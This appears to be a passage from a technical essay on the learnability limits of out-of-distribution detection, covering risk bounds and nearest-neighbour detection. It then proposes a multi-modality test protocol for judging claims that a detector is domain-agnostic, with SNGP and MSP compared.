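One objection to searching for a domain-agnostic detector is that no detector can work for every shift, and theory largely supports this. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and Liu, 2024) proves several theorems giving conditions under which OOD detection is impossible to learn, but notes that some of these conditions may not hold in practice.

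The simplest obstacle is overlap. "I loved it" could be a film review or a restaurant review, so no detector can always tell which collection it came from. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, show that removing the overlap isn't enough. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of incoming inputs is OOD, and define a detector's risk as its overall error rate:

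$$R = (1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{ID}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{OOD}}$$

If all one knows is that ID and OOD inputs never overlap, no learning method can guarantee an expected risk below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ in every case, where $\alpha$ is the share of inputs that are OOD. This is because any finite training set is consistent with infinitely many ways of dividing the input space between ID and OOD. When 10% of inputs are OOD, the bound is 9%. A detector that accepts everything has a risk of 10%, so no method can guarantee an improvement of more than one percentage point over it.

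If every OOD input is more than a known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input, a detector can accept only inputs within $\tau$ of a training example. It then never accepts an OOD input, and it wrongly rejects fewer ID inputs as the training set grows. This is nearest-neighbour detection with $k = 1$ and a threshold of $\tau$.

Garov and Chaudhuri also show that the number of examples needed has a fixed limit if the ID region has a known maximum size. Embeddings scaled to length one meet this condition, since no two can be more than 2 apart. But the limit can be extremely high, because covering a 768-dimensional ball with balls of half its radius takes at least $2^{768}$ of them. Real embeddings occupy far fewer directions, which is presumably why nearest-neighbour detectors work at all.

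These results rule out a detector that works for every shift on every kind of data, but they don't rule out narrower claims that state their conditions. For example, a detector based on embeddings can be general across modalities only to the extent that encoders in those modalities separate ID from OOD inputs. Text encoders often fail to separate unsupported requests from supported ones with similar wording.

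A limited claim for SNGP might be that, on two image collections, one set of assistant requests and one set of DNA sequences, it had a higher AUROC than the same architecture with ordinary training, after tuning two settings on ID data. This claim is more useful than "domain-agnostic" because a reader can see which result would contradict it.

### A test protocol

The following design would support a broader claim at a realistic cost.

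1. **Modalities.** Use text, images and tables. For each, train two architectures, including a transformer, so that a change of modality is not always a change of architecture.
2. **ID sets.** Use five per modality, with class counts ranging from two to at least 100. If a detector had an even chance of beating the baseline on each set, it would win on all five only 3% of the time. (This treats the five as independent, which is generous.)
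3. **Unseen classes.** Hold out classes from the same source. For a two-class ID set, start from a larger collection, such as two newsgroup topics with the others held out.
4. **Background shift.** Collect known classes from a new source, such as other authors, cameras or hospitals. Report these results separately, next to the classifier's accuracy on the same inputs, so that readers can judge whether rejecting them would be useful.
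5. **Fixed settings.** Publish one rule for every setting before testing, and apply it everywhere using only ID data. The rule may produce different numbers, as SNGP's does. Recomputing means, covariances and thresholds is allowed, but choosing settings on OOD examples is not.
6. **Matched text length.** Pair each OOD text with a random ID text and cut both to slightly less than the length of the shorter one. Cutting only the longer text would leave broken endings in one group more often than in the other. Also report the AUROC of length alone on the uncut texts.
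7. **Baseline.** Run MSP on the same trained classifiers, with five random seeds each. Report AUROC, the share of OOD inputs that pass when 95% of ID inputs pass, and the worst result as well as the average.

This comes to 15 ID sets and 150 classifiers, about four times as many as Baran and colleagues trained, and the same classifiers can be used to test every post-hoc detector. A detector can be called domain-agnostic for a given kind of shift if it beats MSP under that shift on all five ID sets in each of the three modalities. If it beats MSP on unseen classes but loses to it under background shift, the claim should mention only unseen classes.
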